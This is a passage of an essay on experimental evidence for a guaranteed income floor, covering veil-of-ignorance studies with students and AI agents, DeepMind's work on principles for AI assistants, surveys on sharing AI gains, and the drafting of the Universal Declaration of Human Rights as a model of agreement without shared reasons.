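Frohlich and Oppenheimer checked whether the design of their experiments had produced the result. They removed every mention of justice from some versions, and in others they gave students $40 and had them share out losses instead of gains. A guaranteed minimum was still the most popular choice. Polish and North American students differed in their finances, ambitions and attitudes to luck, but these differences did not predict which principle a group chose.

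Some students wanted a minimum because they worried about hunger, and one thought that poverty would lead to crime, which would raise everybody's costs. Another wanted everyone to have the basic things and added, "After that I don't really care", which is close to the negative thesis. But the principle the students chose also maximises the average above the minimum, so it fits Crisp's view better than complete indifference to what happens above it.

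### Agreement on a floor but not on its level

The 63 groups set very different minimums. Two in Maryland used a formula based on average income, and the other 61 named amounts from $2,000 to $24,000 a year.

| | Florida | Manitoba | Maryland | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups naming an amount | 10 | 13 | 29 | 9 |
| Mean | $11,272 | $10,269 | $10,983 | $19,733 |
| Median | $10,500 | $10,500 | $11,850 | $21,600 |

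The students' attitudes to redistribution had only a weak effect on which principle they chose, but accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the size of the minimum. Adding location raised this to 57 per cent. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that the students reached the principle through impartial reasoning but settled the amount by bargaining, as people who weighed need, earnings and incentives differently.

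This is plausible, but the amount can change which option the principle selects. In the sample problem, a minimum of $12,000 selects A, as maximising the average does, and a minimum of $15,000 selects D, as Rawls's principle does. One student noticed that setting the minimum too high was "kind of like maximizing the floor". Groups that chose the same principle could therefore disagree almost as much as Rawls and Harsanyi. The 78 per cent figure overstates how much they agreed, although only two of the 61 groups set a minimum below $5,000.

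Many groups that voted unanimously also had members who preferred different principles. When the experiments began, all five members preferred the same principle in only five of the 76 groups that later reached unanimity. Everyone's own preference matched the group's decision in only 20 groups, so in the other 56 at least one member accepted a principle that was not their favourite. Such agreement is weaker than shared conviction, but it may be enough for a promise, which people can accept without thinking it ideal.

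### Replications and higher stakes

*Principles of Distributive Justice* (Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa, 1991) is the Polish researchers' own account of the experiments in Warsaw. Individual students ranked a guaranteed minimum highest and Rawls's principle lowest. Poland had a communist government when the experiments were run, so this is good evidence that the preference is not peculiar to North American capitalism.

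A Japanese experiment gave a different result. In *If You Can Be Reborn, What Is Your Desirable Income Distribution?*, Ogami, Taniguchi and Shibutani (2018) asked people to compare imaginary societies that differed in several ways at once. People preferred a higher lowest income to a higher average, which the researchers took as support for Rawls. But people who want a floor would also want very low incomes to rise, so the preference doesn't show that people would still give priority to the worst-off once everyone had enough.

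Small payments may explain some of the weak support for Rawls elsewhere. A student who drew the lowest class in a practice round lost perhaps a dollar, whereas Rawls was concerned with people's lifetime prospects. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, tried to make a low income matter more. Their subjects in Taiwan chose how to split money between two players without knowing which they would be. The options ranged from 240 and 0 to 80 each, and more equal splits had smaller totals. Afterwards, everyone was paid to move sliders to an exact position. In one version, only players with at least 75 could see the scale that made the task easy.

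A clear majority then chose 80 each. In two earlier experiments without such a penalty, only 9 and 14 per cent of people followed Rawls's principle. Teng and colleagues count this as support for Rawls, but it supports a floor just as well, because 80 each was the only sensible split that gave both players at least 75. The experiment suggests that people care more about a minimum when falling below it costs them something they need.

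Agreement reached behind a veil of ignorance may not last once people know their position. *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* (Czarnik 2006) reports another Polish experiment, in which the vast majority abandoned the fairness norm when their own money was at stake. This is a reason to make a promise binding before anyone knows who will profit from AI, as the Windfall Clause would.

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) also repeated the original experiment, with AI agents in place of students. A guaranteed minimum was the choice of 29 of 33 groups of agents, compared with 23 of 34 human groups in the original studies. But the results depended heavily on the models and the language of the instructions. Fourteen of 33 groups that used Chinese models chose Rawls's principle, compared with four of 33 that used American models. When the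 instructions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree. Because the results vary this much, developers still need to ask people what they would accept.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Google DeepMind researchers have used the veil of ignorance to choose rules for AI. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant earned money by harvesting trees in a game with three computer-controlled players. Some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the worst-off players or harvest as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. In half the conditions, they chose behind the veil, before learning which field was theirs, and in the others they already knew.

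| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | participants played a live game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | neutral labels replaced the descriptions | no significant effect |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a choice in two groups. If half the people who knew their position chose to help the worst off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent of those behind the veil did so. The first study's ratio of 9.3 is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide.

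People behind the veil were also more likely to stick with a choice after it began to cost them money. In the second study, the researchers assigned participants to new fields and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the worst off but would now gain from the other rule, 66 per cent of the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Political views explained very little of what people chose. In the first study, whether a person mentioned fairness was a much better predictor.

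The fifth study called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their effects only in charts, and the veil made no clear difference. People in the earlier studies may therefore have been responding partly to the description of some players as "most disadvantaged".

None of the studies tested a floor. The assistant's rule gave priority to the worst off without setting a level at which a player had enough, and participants could not choose a guaranteed minimum followed by the largest harvest. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles next. Their results are compatible with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer, because people who want a minimum may well help the worst off when the only alternative is to maximise the total. The main studies recruited only people living in the United Kingdom, and in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the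 veil of ignorance* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues said they would like to see the experiment repeated across a wide range of regions and cultures.

### What recent surveys can show

In real politics, people know roughly how rich they are. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a US survey in which 69 per cent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. This shows that a large majority supports sharing the gains, but it doesn't show support for a guaranteed minimum.

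The largest recent survey, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), tested 79 policies for an economy transformed by AI, including a sovereign wealth fund, wage insurance and payments for people's data. It gave respondents arguments for and against them. CSAIP, a group that combines polling with policy design, concluded that Americans are increasingly anxious about losing work but have not agreed on what to do.

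Older polls measured support for a guaranteed income directly. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 45 per cent of Americans favoured paying every adult $1,000 a month and 54 per cent opposed it. In the 2016 European Social Survey, support for a basic income that would cover essential living costs, with no amount specified, ranged from about a third of people in Norway to four-fifths in Lithuania. People can oppose a basic income and still support a floor, and many Norwegians may have preferred to keep a welfare state that already provides one. All these surveys concern payments within one country, so they are weak evidence of whether people would support a floor for everyone on Earth.

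### The vote of 1948

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best evidence of worldwide agreement on a minimum, at least among governments. On 10 December 1948, the UN General Assembly adopted it by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Honduras and Yemen did not vote.

The abstaining countries had different objections. The Soviet Union and five other communist states thought the text said too little about the duties of states and could be used as an excuse to interfere in states' internal affairs. Saudi Arabia objected mainly to the right to change one's religion. South Africa, which was beginning to introduce apartheid, thought the list of rights went too far.

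A commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt had prepared the text over nearly two years. The Canadian lawyer John Humphrey wrote the first draft, using constitutions from many countries, and René Cassin revised it. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon argued about its philosophy, and the drafters eventually avoided taking sides. They rejected a reference to God and removed "by nature" from a sentence about human reason and conscience so that believers and atheists could both accept it.

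The French philosopher Jacques Maritain described this kind of agreement. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had asked thinkers around the world about the basis of human rights. Maritain recalled that when somebody expressed surprise that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights, they replied that they agreed on condition that nobody asked them why. He was writing about UNESCO's discussions, which had little influence on the UN's text. People often repeat the remark as a description of the UN's drafters, and it does fit what they did. The drafters also avoided settling how much is "adequate", just as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students found it much easier to agree on having a minimum than on its amount.

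### Agreeing without the same reasons

One of the two main philosophical accounts of how such agreement can work is Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Christian might support a floor because every person is made in God's image, and a utilitarian because food does more good for the hungry than for the well fed. An overlapping consensus differs from a truce, which each side would abandon if it became strong enough to win.

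In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls treated a social minimum that covers citizens' basic needs as a constitutional essential, but not his own principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. He thought reasonable people would disagree much more about that principle. The experiments support him on this point, although he was writing about citizens of one democracy, not the whole world.

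The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less demanding kind of agreement, which he called incompletely theorised. People often agree on a particular decision without agreeing on a general theory behind it. Two judges may both find that a worker's dismissal was unlawful, one because it was unfair and the other because such dismissals harm the economy. Sunstein also noted the opposite case, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Agreement that "everyone should have enough" is an example. If people agreed on a promise of $3.00 a day for different reasons, that would be an agreement of the first kind.

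Such agreements are useful because people can act on them without settling philosophical disputes, but they may not last when circumstances change. For example, one person may support a floor to prevent starvation and another to let everyone take part in society, and both may accept the same amount today. If AI then makes most people ten times richer, the second person has a strong reason to raise the floor and the first has none.

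Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind who also worked on the veil-of-ignorance studies, applied Rawls's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people can accept despite their moral differences, instead of trying to find the one true morality. He proposed human rights as a possible overlapping consensus, since thinkers have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. He also suggested the veil of ignorance and methods from social choice theory. In 2023 Anthropic put a version of the human rights proposal into practice by basing some of the principles it used to train Claude on the Universal Declaration.

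One later criticism is that this approach may give one moral tradition too much authority. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), by the computer scientist Kush Varshney, objects to imposing a supposedly universal morality on AI systems and argues for making room for several traditions. This criticism is stronger against a detailed code of behaviour than against a right not to starve, which few traditions reject. Human rights also leave many of an AI system's choices open and can conflict with each other, for example when free speech threatens somebody's privacy.

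The main limitation of applying Gabriel's proposal to a floor is that it concerns how AI systems should behave. People could all agree that an AI system must never help anyone deprive a village of food and still disagree about whether its developer must help feed the village.

### The peoples who could not vote

Most of Africa and much of Asia had no vote on the Declaration in 1948. Only four African countries were UN members, and one was South Africa, which denied the vote to most of its people. By the UN's count, 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories when the UN was founded in 1945. India, Pakistan and Burma became independent in time to vote for the Declaration. Britain, France and Belgium also voted for it, while ruling colonies whose people lacked many of the rights it lists. The American Anthropological Association had warned in 1947 that such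 a declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America.

Defenders reply that non-Western delegates did much of the work on the Declaration. Besides Chang and Malik, they included Hansa Mehta of India, who is credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings", and Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile, who pressed for economic and social rights. This is a good answer to the charge that the Declaration is purely Western, but Mehta could not consent for people in Kenya or Algeria.

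The actions of former colonies after independence are better evidence. At a 1955 meeting in Bandung, Indonesia, 29 African and Asian governments endorsed the UN's human-rights principles and took note of the Declaration as a common standard. By 1966 the UN had more than twice as many members as in 1948, many of them former colonies, and the General Assembly adopted the economic Covenant by 105 votes to none. The new members had helped to put a people's right to self-determination, which the Declaration lacks, in the Covenant's first article. At a 1993 conference in Vienna, 171 states reaffirmed their commitment to the Declaration.

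These votes greatly weaken the objection about colonies, but governments cast them all, including dictatorships that had never asked their citizens. Joining a treaty can also be an easy way to gain respectability. A developer that wants to claim worldwide support for a floor would do better to cite the Covenant than the 1948 vote, and would still have to ask people what level they would accept.
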